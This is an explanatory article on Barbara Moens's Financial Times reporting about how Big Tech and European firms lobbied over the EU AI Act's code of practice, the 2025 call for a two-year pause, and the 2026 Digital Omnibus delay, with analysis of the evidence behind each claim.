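# Barbara Moens's reporting on how technology companies lobby the EU over AI and digital rules

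## Barbara Moens and the rules that companies lobby over

Barbara Moens is an EU correspondent for the Financial Times (FT) in Brussels, covering technology, digital and competition policy. In 2025 and 2026, much of her work concerned a dispute over how strictly the European Union should regulate artificial intelligence and online platforms. Companies that wanted softer rules or later deadlines included the largest US technology groups ("Big Tech"), chiefly Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, and several well-known European firms. The dispute centred on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, whose duties take effect in stages.

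Moens came to the subject from politics and trade. She covered Belgian politics for the daily De Tijd, then moved to Politico Europe, which covers the EU institutions. The Org's career profile, *Barbara Moens*, lists her there as both senior trade correspondent and chief EU correspondent. Talking Biz News reported that the FT hired her from Politico to cover competition and tech. She started in January 2025. She studied history and international relations, held a Fulbright scholarship at the Missouri School of Journalism and has taught journalism in Brussels.

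### How an EU law takes shape

Most EU laws go through the ordinary legislative procedure, and lobbyists have different people to see at each stage. The procedure begins in the European Commission, the EU's executive, which alone can propose most laws. One of its departments consults the public, estimates costs and benefits in an impact assessment, and writes a draft. Companies can answer the consultation like anyone else. They can also ask to meet the officials writing the text, their directors, and each commissioner's small political staff. Changing a law is easiest at this point, because nobody has yet defended the wording in public.

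EU officials often want to hear from companies. Wiedemann, in *Firm Lobbying in the European Union*, argues that EU lobbying is mostly a supply of information to policymakers rather than a trade of favours, though companies may still gain privately from it. In trade policy, which Moens used to cover, the Commission itself seeks business input because company support strengthens its position against foreign countries and the EU's own governments. *Trade Policy Lobbying in the European Union*, a scholarly survey, calls this "reverse lobbying". When Washington pressed the EU over its planned competition rules for platforms, the commissioner for the internal market answered that the companies had already taken part in discussions before the draft and that "we don't need any extra lobbying", PYMNTS reported in *EU Internal Markets Chief Claims US Commerce Chief Is Lobbying for Big Tech*.

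Two internal checks follow. First, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the impact assessment. *Inside Job* (2022), a campaign report, accuses business lobbyists of using the board to weaken a law on human rights and environmental damage in supply chains. Then the other Commission departments comment on the draft. Drafts often leak at this stage because many more people have a copy. Once the commissioners adopt the text, it becomes a formal proposal and the Commission publishes it.

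In the European Parliament, a committee handles the proposed law, and one of its members, the rapporteur, drafts the first set of changes. Each of the other political groups appoints a "shadow" to negotiate with the rapporteur. These few MEPs (members of the European Parliament), their assistants and their groups' advisers matter far more to a lobbyist than the remaining seven hundred or so MEPs, who mostly vote as their group recommends. Companies bring them briefing papers and often amendments ready to submit. Foreign governments lobby them too. *US Department of Commerce lobbies lead Digital Markets Act negotiator in European Parliament* (2022), an FT story from before Moens joined the paper, covers one such case.

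Member governments work on the same proposal in the Council, where they amend and adopt laws. National officials go through it line by line, ambassadors take up what the officials cannot settle, and ministers approve the result. Approval normally requires 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population, so one large country can greatly affect the outcome. A company can lobby the ministry at home, where it may employ thousands of people, or the country's diplomats in Brussels. This lobbying is less visible to the public than lobbying of the Commission or the Parliament.

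How much influence a foreign company can buy at this stage is unclear. *Big Tech Lobbying in the EU*, an academic article written while the platform competition rules were still under negotiation, concluded that Big Tech had spent heavily and failed, and that domestic economic interests drove the positions of governments and MEPs. More recently, however, Duffy (2026), writing for the German campaign group LobbyControl in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, says that Germany and Ireland support Big Tech's push to weaken European data protection. Both accounts can be right if foreign companies get furthest where a government has its own reasons to agree with them.

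When Parliament and Council each have a position, small teams from both meet privately with the Commission in negotiations called trilogues. Lobbyists then have a smaller group to reach, made up of the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs, the diplomats of the country holding the Council's six-month presidency, and the Commission officials in the room. Those who cannot reach them look for leaked compromise texts. Parliament and Council then vote on the deal, usually without reopening it, and the law appears in the EU's Official Journal. The AI Act took a little over three years to pass. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and ministers gave final approval in May 2024.

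Companies still have much to lobby over after a law is adopted. The Commission has to write guidelines, standards bodies have to turn legal duties into technical specifications, and any proposal to amend the law starts the legislative process again. The Commission made such a proposal in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package to amend the AI Act, the data protection law and other digital laws.

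The EU's public Transparency Register records some of this activity, listing organisations that lobby EU institutions, along with their declared spending. Lobbyists need an entry to get a Parliament access badge or a meeting with a commissioner, but Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) still calls the system "ultimately voluntary" and suggests that spending is under-reported. It cites the food industry's federation, which declared between €200,000 and €299,999 a year on a total turnover of €5.4 million. The register had 17,501 registrants in June 2026, according to AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026).

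### What her kinds of source can establish

Moens's reporting draws on evidence of varying strength: leaked drafts, letters obtained early, comments from anonymous officials, and on-the-record interviews.

A leaked draft proves only that a text with certain wording existed inside an institution on a certain date. The commissioners may not adopt that wording, and the draft seldom shows who asked for it. Officials sometimes leak a plan to kill it or to find out how others will react, so publication can itself change the next version. If the final text differs, a reader cannot easily tell whether the draft was already out of date or the story had an effect.

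The best check is the published official proposal, since anyone can compare the two texts. Where no official version appears, a citizen can use the EU's access-to-documents rules, though this takes patience. In *US paper on DMA negotiations*, Henning (2022) asked the Commission on 2 February 2022 for an American policy paper that a Politico article had mentioned. The Commission's reply was dated 9 March, and Henning then applied for a second review.

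The New York Times' *Big Tech Turns Its Lobbyists Loose on Europe, Alarming Regulators* (2020) described a leaked Google plan to have "academic allies" question new EU rules, to erode support for the rules within the Commission and to enlist US officials against them. Google confirmed that the document was genuine. It shows what the company intended to do in 2020, but not whether any of it worked.

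Letters are easier to verify, because the signatories can confirm them and generally want the publicity. In July 2025, for example, European chief executives asked in a letter for a pause in the AI Act. Such a letter shows who asked for what, and when. If the Commission later does something similar, the letter may have influenced it, but officials may also have had the idea already or heard it from a government.

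Unnamed officials supply what documents leave out, such as who objected in a meeting or which options a commissioner's staff is weighing. Anonymity lets them talk, but it also keeps readers from judging their rank or motive. Their accounts are most useful when a second source or a later document supports them. In an on-the-record interview, a named person takes responsibility for a position, and others can hold the speaker to it. But a commissioner who rules out a delay in an interview is stating the official position, which may lag behind what the drafting officials are doing.

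The FT has also used public records. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) describes a count for which the newspaper compared the Transparency Register with meeting records from the Parliament and the Commission. Outsiders can repeat such a count, unlike an anonymous briefing. But records sometimes mislead. Three campaign groups, including the Dutch organisation SOMO, reported that one in five participants at Commission workshops in 2024 had direct links to Big Tech, and that most had not disclosed them. SOMO later issued a correction saying that many of the participants had disclosed their links.

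### The two platform laws

The Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets competition rules for the largest online platforms, which the Commission designates as "gatekeepers" once they pass certain thresholds. The rules are fixed "do's and don'ts", in the words of the Centre for European Reform. For instance, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals. The thresholds ignore nationality, but six of the seven gatekeepers are American. IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, links this to Washington's treatment of enforcement as a trade provocation.

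The Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle illegal content, systemic risks and transparency. Larger platforms face stricter duties. The strictest apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess and reduce the risks they create for society. *How Trump protects Big Tech from Big Brussels* (The Irish Times, 2025) explained that the Commission can fine big companies billions of euros for serious breaches of these laws.

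### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

The AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and another for the general-purpose AI models that many of them are built on.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. With narrow exceptions, it bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in schools. The next level is high-risk systems, which could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts or medical devices. An annex lists others by use, such as sorting job applications, scoring a person's credit, grading exams, or helping the police or border guards. A company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that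 it conforms to the rules before selling it. Companies that use the system have lighter duties. For a third group, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, people must be told that they are dealing with a machine or looking at artificial content. Most other systems face almost no new requirements.

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, is one that can do many kinds of task. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model may pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

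This structure helps explain why such different companies ended up lobbying over the same law. Only a small number of developers, most of them American, make the largest general-purpose models. The high-risk rules reach much further into the European economy, to banks, machine builders, hospitals and employers. The 2024 law gave them these dates, some of which later amendments moved:

| Date in the original Act | What was to start |
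|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most high-risk duties, most disclosure duties, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in already regulated products; deadline for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |

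The makers of general-purpose models would have legal duties for a full year before the Commission could fine them for breaking those duties. Fines can then reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What the code of practice does

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms. For example, it requires a copyright policy but doesn't specify what a developer's software should do when it collects text from the web. The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 fills in such details to show providers how to comply. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) count 40 measures in the code, grouped under transparency, copyright, and safety and security. One copyright measure commits signatories to use web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file websites use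 to tell automated visitors which pages to leave alone.

Independent experts chosen by the Commission began writing the code in July 2024, and nearly 1,400 participants joined the first round. The experts missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the fourth and final version came out in July amid complaints from several sides about its content. On 1 August, one day before the duties began, the Commission's AI Office and a board of member-state representatives published their assessment of whether the code was adequate.

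Under the Act, a provider that signs the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist, and the Commission must take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing adds no new legal duties. A provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets the same duties, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. Signing therefore makes enforcement more predictable for a company, in exchange for specific promises that the Commission can check.

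The Commission could also give the code more force by approving it through an implementing act, unless a qualified majority of national experts votes against approval. The code would then have general validity across the EU. Meta refused to sign the code, as Marcelin and Apraxine note, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models still apply to the company.

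## The code of practice and the call for a two-year pause, 2025

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. In February, while the experts were still drafting it, the company's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had called it "unworkable and infeasible", according to National Technology News' *Dozens Of European Companies Urge Delay To AI Act Implementation*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, criticised the code's measures on copyright and third-party testing.

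### What the companies wanted changed

The fullest account of these objections is *Coded for Privileged Access*, published in April 2025 by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. The group and its German partner, LobbyControl, interviewed participants and obtained confidential papers by Meta, Google and Microsoft. In its paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft told member governments that the draft went beyond the AI Act, and objected in particular to its list of risks and copyright measures.

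The list mattered because the Act does not spell out each of the "systemic risks" that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Signatories could more easily ignore any risk the code left off the list. Fortune traced the list through three drafts. The first named large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and the second named large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values. Both included large-scale discrimination. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved discrimination and risks to democratic processes to a separate list "for potential consideration".

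Google and Microsoft had used identical words to ask for the change on discrimination. This is good evidence that the two rivals coordinated or copied from a common text, but weaker evidence that they caused the change. The experts also read comments from many other participants, and may have decided for themselves that discrimination is not a risk specific to the most capable models. Under the third draft, signatories had to consider the optional risks only where these were reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities".

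On copyright, the second draft asked developers to carry out "due diligence" on datasets they got from others, while the third asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. The third draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with a promise of reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Rights holders, like the companies, were also unhappy. Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan* that in late March a coalition of publishers, journalists and film and music businesses attacked the third draft, saying it failed to make AI companies respect copyright law.

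The campaigners also complained about access. The experts held separate workshops for model providers, and US companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Google, however, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the developers were a small minority but had separate workshops. Several of the campaigners' sources are anonymous, and the Commission did not reply to the campaigners before publication, but anyone can check the wording changes against the drafts.

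### The negotiators' letter

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. The FT was first to report the letter, and Fortune later published it in full. The signatories were five sitting MEPs, two former ones and Carme Artigas, the former Spanish minister who had led the talks for the Council. They came from more than one political camp and included the Parliament's rapporteur, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, and the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss.

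In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". The Act first singles out certain models by their capabilities or reach. Their providers must then assess every systemic risk the models pose, which the Act defines to include risks to fundamental rights and "society as a whole". The signatories argued that the third draft of the code wrongly used the criteria for selecting models to narrow the list of risks too. They also argued that only legislators may settle the essential rules of an EU law, and they asked Virkkunen to reject the code if necessary.

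The duty in the Act would have stayed in force whatever the experts wrote. But the negotiators worried that a company could follow the code, ignore these risks and still use its signature as evidence that it had complied with the Act.

The Commission told Fortune that it would not take a position until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP and one of the experts writing the code, welcomed the letter's suggestions on wording. Benifei met the Commission's AI Office on the day the letter went out and was fairly hopeful afterwards, saying "there is space for improvement".

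### The meeting of 2 July and the final text

By early summer the code was late and the developers had some leverage, because a voluntary code that no large company signed would be of little use. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that some in the EU were judging the code's success by whether Big Tech signed it, which let companies threaten not to sign. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official. They also wrote that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

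Two days later, on Wednesday 2 July, Commission officials met AI companies in Brussels. Firstpost's *European firms in panic over EU's AI Act* (2025), which draws on the FT's reporting, describes a "crunch meeting" with big US technology groups about a softened draft of the code. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) describes officials presenting a final draft to "AI model providers", which could include European developers. Neither article names any company or official who attended. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) describes the companies as helping to revise the Act itself, but also says the talks focused on the code. Model providers therefore saw a near-final text eight days before the public did. It is not known whether they secured any changes that day.

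The Commission published the code on 10 July. In *EU pushes ahead with AI code of practice*, the FT reported that Brussels had gone ahead despite "fierce lobbying from the US government and Big Tech groups". Signatories promise technical measures to stop their models from reproducing copyrighted material, a firmer commitment than the reasonable efforts in the third draft. Makers of the most advanced models agree to monitor them after release and give outside evaluators access. The FT added that the code leaves companies some leeway in identifying risks.

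In March, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, has ten, though a shorter list is not necessarily weaker. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not among them, but signatories must also look for further systemic risks under five broad headings, one of which is fundamental rights. The negotiators thus got back a duty to consider such risks, but each company has considerable leeway to decide whether its own model poses them.

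The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include many Big Tech companies, said that the code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" and left signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. Campaign groups and members of the Parliament had accused the Commission of watering the text down under pressure from Washington and Big Tech. CCIA was comparing signatories with companies that did not sign, while the critics were comparing the code with earlier drafts. According to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*, Benifei and his Irish colleague Michael McNamara welcomed the "compromise" as a first level of protection but worried about how it would work in practice.

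### Who signed

Kaplan announced Meta's decision on 18 July. He said that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the Act, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He also claimed European support, saying in the statement carried by TheFly that 44 of Europe's largest businesses, "including Bosch, Siemens, SAP, Airbus and BNP", had asked the Commission to stop the clock. The published list of signatories includes Airbus, BNP Paribas and Siemens Energy, which is a separate company from Siemens, but not Bosch, SAP or Siemens itself.

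Unlike Meta, most of its competitors signed the code. Kroet (2025) reports that on 1 August the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Although Google signed, its executive Kent Walker warned that the code risked "slowing down Europe's development and deployment of AI", as quoted in Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

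By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic and the European developers Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the five Big Tech groups, three had signed, one had refused and Apple was not on the list. Google and Microsoft signed after months of objecting to the drafts.

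### The chief executives' letter

The second campaign, publicly led by European executives, sought more than changes to the wording of a code. In *European CEOs urge Brussels to halt landmark AI Act*, Moens and a colleague reported that the heads of 44 companies had asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to pause the law for two years. The FT had obtained their letter, which came out on 3 July 2025, the day after the meeting on the code.

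The EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of more than 110 organisations led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the call for a two-year pause. The signatories included the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and TotalEnergies, along with those of the AI developers Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Many of the other signatories run start-ups, so headlines about "Europe's biggest companies" were only partly right.

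They wanted the Commission to propose a "clock-stop" before the Act's main obligations took effect. The pause would cover the duties for general-purpose models, which were less than a month away, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. Their main reason was that companies could not prepare properly while the code was unpublished and the guidelines and technical standards were unfinished. They also complained that "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" would hold back European AI developers and keep other industries from using AI as widely as their competitors.

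The signatories' argument about the code went out of date within a week. Their argument about standards still held and was stronger, since a manufacturer can hardly design a product to an unfinished specification. But they wanted the two years for "further simplification of the new rules" as well as for compliance, and said they had detailed proposals ready. If companies expect a law to be rewritten during a pause, they have less reason to use that time to prepare for it.

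Reports differ on how many people signed. The FT reported 44 signatories. AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives, Quinn's *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act* counted 49, and Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* gave a figure of nearly 50. The organiser's page listed 58 names in July 2026. The most likely explanation is that the FT worked from an early copy and people kept adding their names. The count also depends on whether association representatives are included. Six of the 58 represent associations or similar groups, such as the German Startup Association, and heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* included heads of associations in its total of 46.

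Some reports also conflated this letter with another from the same week. On 1 July, more than 30 founders of and investors in European start-ups, including people from Synthesia, Lovable and Voi, published their own appeal, calling the Act "a rushed ticking time bomb". According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), they wanted a pause until there was legal clarity; they set no two-year term. They feared that countries would apply the rules on general-purpose models differently, and that US companies with more money for lawyers would cope better with the differences.

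In EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), digital rights groups, academics and other experts rejected any attempt to delay or reopen the law.

### Was this Big Tech lobbying?

The label fits the dispute over the drafts reasonably well. Google, Microsoft and Meta made specific demands, and the third draft met several of them. But European business lobbied too. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter of the code.

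Both US and European companies called for a pause. CCIA's European office had asked EU leaders for one in late June, before either of the European letters, as InnovationAus reported in *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act*. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, supported the idea. A Reuters report, published by Citizen Digital as *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*, listed Alphabet, Meta, Mistral and ASML among the companies urging a delay. The US groups certainly benefited from having Airbus and Mercedes-Benz make the same request, and Kaplan used their letter to support his case. This doesn't show that the US groups were behind the European companies' request. European manufacturers, banks and airlines had their own reasons to worry about the high-risk rules.

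Some of the support came from European companies that depend on American AI models, which can lead them to defend their suppliers' interests. Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company that signed the chief executives' letter, told Sifted that it was comfortable with "90% of the AI Act". He wanted a clear line between the "provider" of an AI system, who has the heavier duties, and the "deployer" who uses it, and he wanted all 27 EU countries to interpret the law the same way. He also feared that OpenAI and other US developers might withdraw from Europe if the rules became too strict, leaving companies like his without the best models.

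In other respects their interests conflict. The less a model's developer does to check that AI products are safe and lawful, the more the companies that build on the model have to do. Civil society groups accused the code's drafters of shifting this work to those companies, which they called a long-standing aim of Big Tech. European businesses also worried about liability for copyright infringement when they use such models, according to SiliconANGLE. A bank or a car maker would benefit on both points from stricter duties for Google and OpenAI, but the chief executives asked for a pause in those duties too.

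Mistral's presence among the signatories may help explain why. It makes general-purpose models, so it falls under the same rules as its US rivals. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said earlier in 2025 that Europe's main problem was fragmented markets and slow adoption of AI rather than regulation. He signed the letter anyway. Mistral and Black Forest Labs both asked for the law to be delayed and then prepared to comply with it by signing the code, much as Google did.

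### The Commission's answer

The Commission rejected a pause the day after the chief executives' letter. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He also ruled out a grace period. He said Parliament and Council had written the dates into the law, and the Commission's job was to enforce it.

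This was narrower than it sounded, because although the Commission cannot suspend a law by itself, it can propose an amendment. Regnier left room for one by pointing to a "simplification omnibus" due later in the year. He was also willing to discuss when signatories would have to start applying the code, and mentioned the end of 2025. When reporters asked about an interview in which Virkkunen had reportedly said that a decision on stopping the clock would come the following month, Regnier did not deny it. He said only that the standards would be ready "when they will be ready".

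The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned, so the companies did not get that half of their request. In September a Commission director, Yvo Volman, told MEPs that "an overall moratorium" was not on the table, as Euronews reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). The word "overall" left room to delay the high-risk rules, which the EU later postponed.

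Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's biggest tech CEOs form lobby group to von der Leyen* that the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens formed a standing group in June 2026 with direct access to von der Leyen. Three of the seven companies, Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had signed the letter of July 2025. The group wants the EU to cut rules faster, which would also suit US companies. But it also wants the EU to rethink merger policy so that European companies can grow large enough to compete with Chinese companies and with American ones such as Google and Microsoft.

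## The leaked plan to delay parts of the AI Act, and what became law

On 7 November 2025, the FT reported that officials were drafting a pause for parts of the AI Act, four months after the Commission had ruled one out. The newspaper described a draft of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission planned to adopt on 19 November. The Irish Times reprinted the story without a reporter's name as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act*.

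### The draft and the pressure around it

The FT focused on a one-year "grace period" for companies that broke the rules on the highest-risk uses of AI. It also reported a one-year pause for generative AI systems (which produce text, images, audio or video) already on the market. Fines for breaching the Act's new transparency rules would not start until August 2027, and the Commission's AI Office would take over more of the enforcement. MLex also saw an early draft, which, according to PYMNTS, would give companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized some of the lighter paperwork and penalties that the Act already allows smaller ones.

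Other readers of the draft described it differently. According to *LEAKED* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, the one-year grace period covers machine-readable watermarks, which let software recognise content as AI-generated. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft would merge data laws but not shift the AI rules. The FT's own quotation supports CMS's reading. In it, the draft would give generative AI providers time to adapt "without disrupting the market", a phrase the Commission later used to justify a delay for marking AI content. The FT may therefore have misread a grace period for watermarks as one for high-risk systems. Or its sources may have been discussing an option outside the draft, since CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* mentions "earlier expectations" of a blanket one-year delay.

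The story quotes an unnamed "senior EU official" as saying that Brussels was "engaging" with the Trump administration about changes to its digital rules, including the AI Act. It remains unknown what Washington asked for or whether the Commission changed anything as a result. Officials warned that the draft could still change. A Commission spokesperson said only that "various options are being considered" for delaying "targeted parts" of the Act, and that the EU remained "fully behind" it.

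The newspaper inferred the link between the pressure and the plan. The FT wrote that the Commission acted "amid intense pressure" from Big Tech and the US government, and the reprint's headline uses the phrase "after pressure from big tech". Both phrases literally describe timing, though most readers will take them to mean cause. The FT did give a plausible motive: officials were wary of provoking President Trump, who might cut off intelligence or weapons for Ukraine or start a trade war. But it also mentioned lobbying by European groups and the EU's wish to compete with the US and China.

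### From the draft to the law

The proposal the Commission adopted twelve days later went much further than a grace period for watermarks. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission confirmed that companies had the means to comply, such as technical standards or official guidelines. Companies would then have six months for the uses listed in the Act, such as sorting job applications, and twelve months for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Without that confirmation, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

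The Commission estimated that the changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did not write an impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no policy options to compare. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board therefore had no assessment to examine, and the public has no official comparison of, for example, a six-month delay with a sixteen-month one.

Parliament and Council had little time, because most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Governments agreed their position on 13 March and two parliamentary committees adopted theirs on 18 March, according to the Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Negotiators expected a deal in late April but could not agree on products covered by EU safety law, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. They reached a deal on 7 May. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* dates the final votes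 to 16 June in Parliament and 29 June in the Council. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

| | Leaked draft, early November 2025 | Proposal, 19 November 2025 | Law, agreed 7 May and approved 29 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties | One-year grace period (FT); no shift (Table.Media) | 6 or 12 months after standards or guidance are ready, and at the latest 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
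| Marking AI content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | One year's grace | Six months' grace, to 2 February 2027 | Four months' grace, to 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for transparency breaches | From August 2027 | No separate delay | No separate delay |
| AI Office | More central enforcement | Supervises AI systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines | Much as proposed, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and finance |

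The law delayed the high-risk duties by sixteen months for listed uses and by twelve for regulated products. The chief executives who wrote to von der Leyen in July 2025 had asked for a two-year delay. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to standards and adopted the latest dates in the Commission's proposal as fixed dates.

The grace period for makers of generative AI to mark content shrank from twelve months to six and then to four, and the delay in fines disappeared. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in force. The law also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system was not designed for this can still break the ban if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the safeguards are inadequate.

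A stronger AI Office gives a company such as Google a single supervisor for many of its AI products instead of a different authority in each country. But the Office can also inspect the company's premises, order access to its systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The Commission did lose its power to give codes of practice general validity across the EU, though companies can still rely on a code that it has assessed as adequate.

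Manufacturers gained an exemption that the Commission had not proposed, so the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which determines whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, performance or quality control is now excluded, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

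The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The original Act had a similar exception, but the later start dates let more systems qualify for it.

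### The campaign groups' comparison

The most detailed case that lobbying shaped the proposal is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), published in January. For each main change in the Digital Omnibus, the two groups compared the Commission's wording with the demands of Google, Microsoft, Meta and their trade associations. They found those demands in replies to the Commission's consultation, in letters and position papers, and in the German parliament's lobby register. Readers can check most of the quotations through the links.

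CCIA wanted the Commission to postpone the Act until at least twelve months after guidance, codes or standards became available. DigitalEurope, an association whose members include all the Big Tech companies, asked for the same interval after the standards for high-risk systems were published. The Commission adopted their idea of tying the start date to standards, but allowed only six months for the listed uses and set a final deadline.

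The Commission's proposal also matched a request from Dot Europe, another association with Big Tech members, to drop a public registration requirement. Under the 2024 Act, a provider may decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must still enter the system in an EU database, so that outsiders can see that it has claimed this exception. Parliament and Council shortened the form but kept registration, which they called "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

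The groups conclude that a year-long campaign by Big Tech and the Trump administration to delay the Act "has clearly paid off". The matches they found between companies' requests and the Commission's changes are good evidence that the companies got much of what they wanted, but weaker evidence of why. The groups started from the changes and looked for companies that had asked for them, without counting the requests that the Commission turned down. They quote some of these themselves, including Meta's request to pause the implementation and enforcement of the whole Act and DigitalEurope's request to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether.

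Other people had often asked for the same things. The Commission received 513 replies to its call for evidence on the package and another 106 from small and medium-sized businesses. The campaigners themselves believe insurers, rather than Big Tech, were decisive in one change, which would let companies make more decisions about people by computer alone. Some of the matches between companies' requests and the Commission's proposals are also inexact. The Commission proposed that companies could refuse requests from people for their own data if they were abusing the right of access. The campaigners connect this with a paper in which Google asked the German government for an exemption, but Google wanted to refuse requests that took "disproportionate effort", which is a different test. Distinctive wording copied from a company's paper would be stronger evidence, as would an internal note in which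 an official gave a company's request as the reason for a change.

The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the technology companies and their associations to reply, according to its *EU* page. Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond, and CCIA declined to comment. DigitalEurope, Apple and TikTok were among those that rejected the claims in a later Corporate Europe Observatory report on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law.

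### Late standards, European industry and the design of the Act

Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told the FT in February 2025 that the EU was scaling back its technology rules to become more competitive, and not because of pressure from Big Tech or the Trump administration, according to Telecom Live's *Donald Trump may have given ‘biggest-ever European gift’ to Apple, Google, Microsoft*. She said this nine months before the omnibus, so her denial concerned the general policy and not this particular delay. A commissioner would also be expected to deny such pressure whether or not Washington had influenced her.

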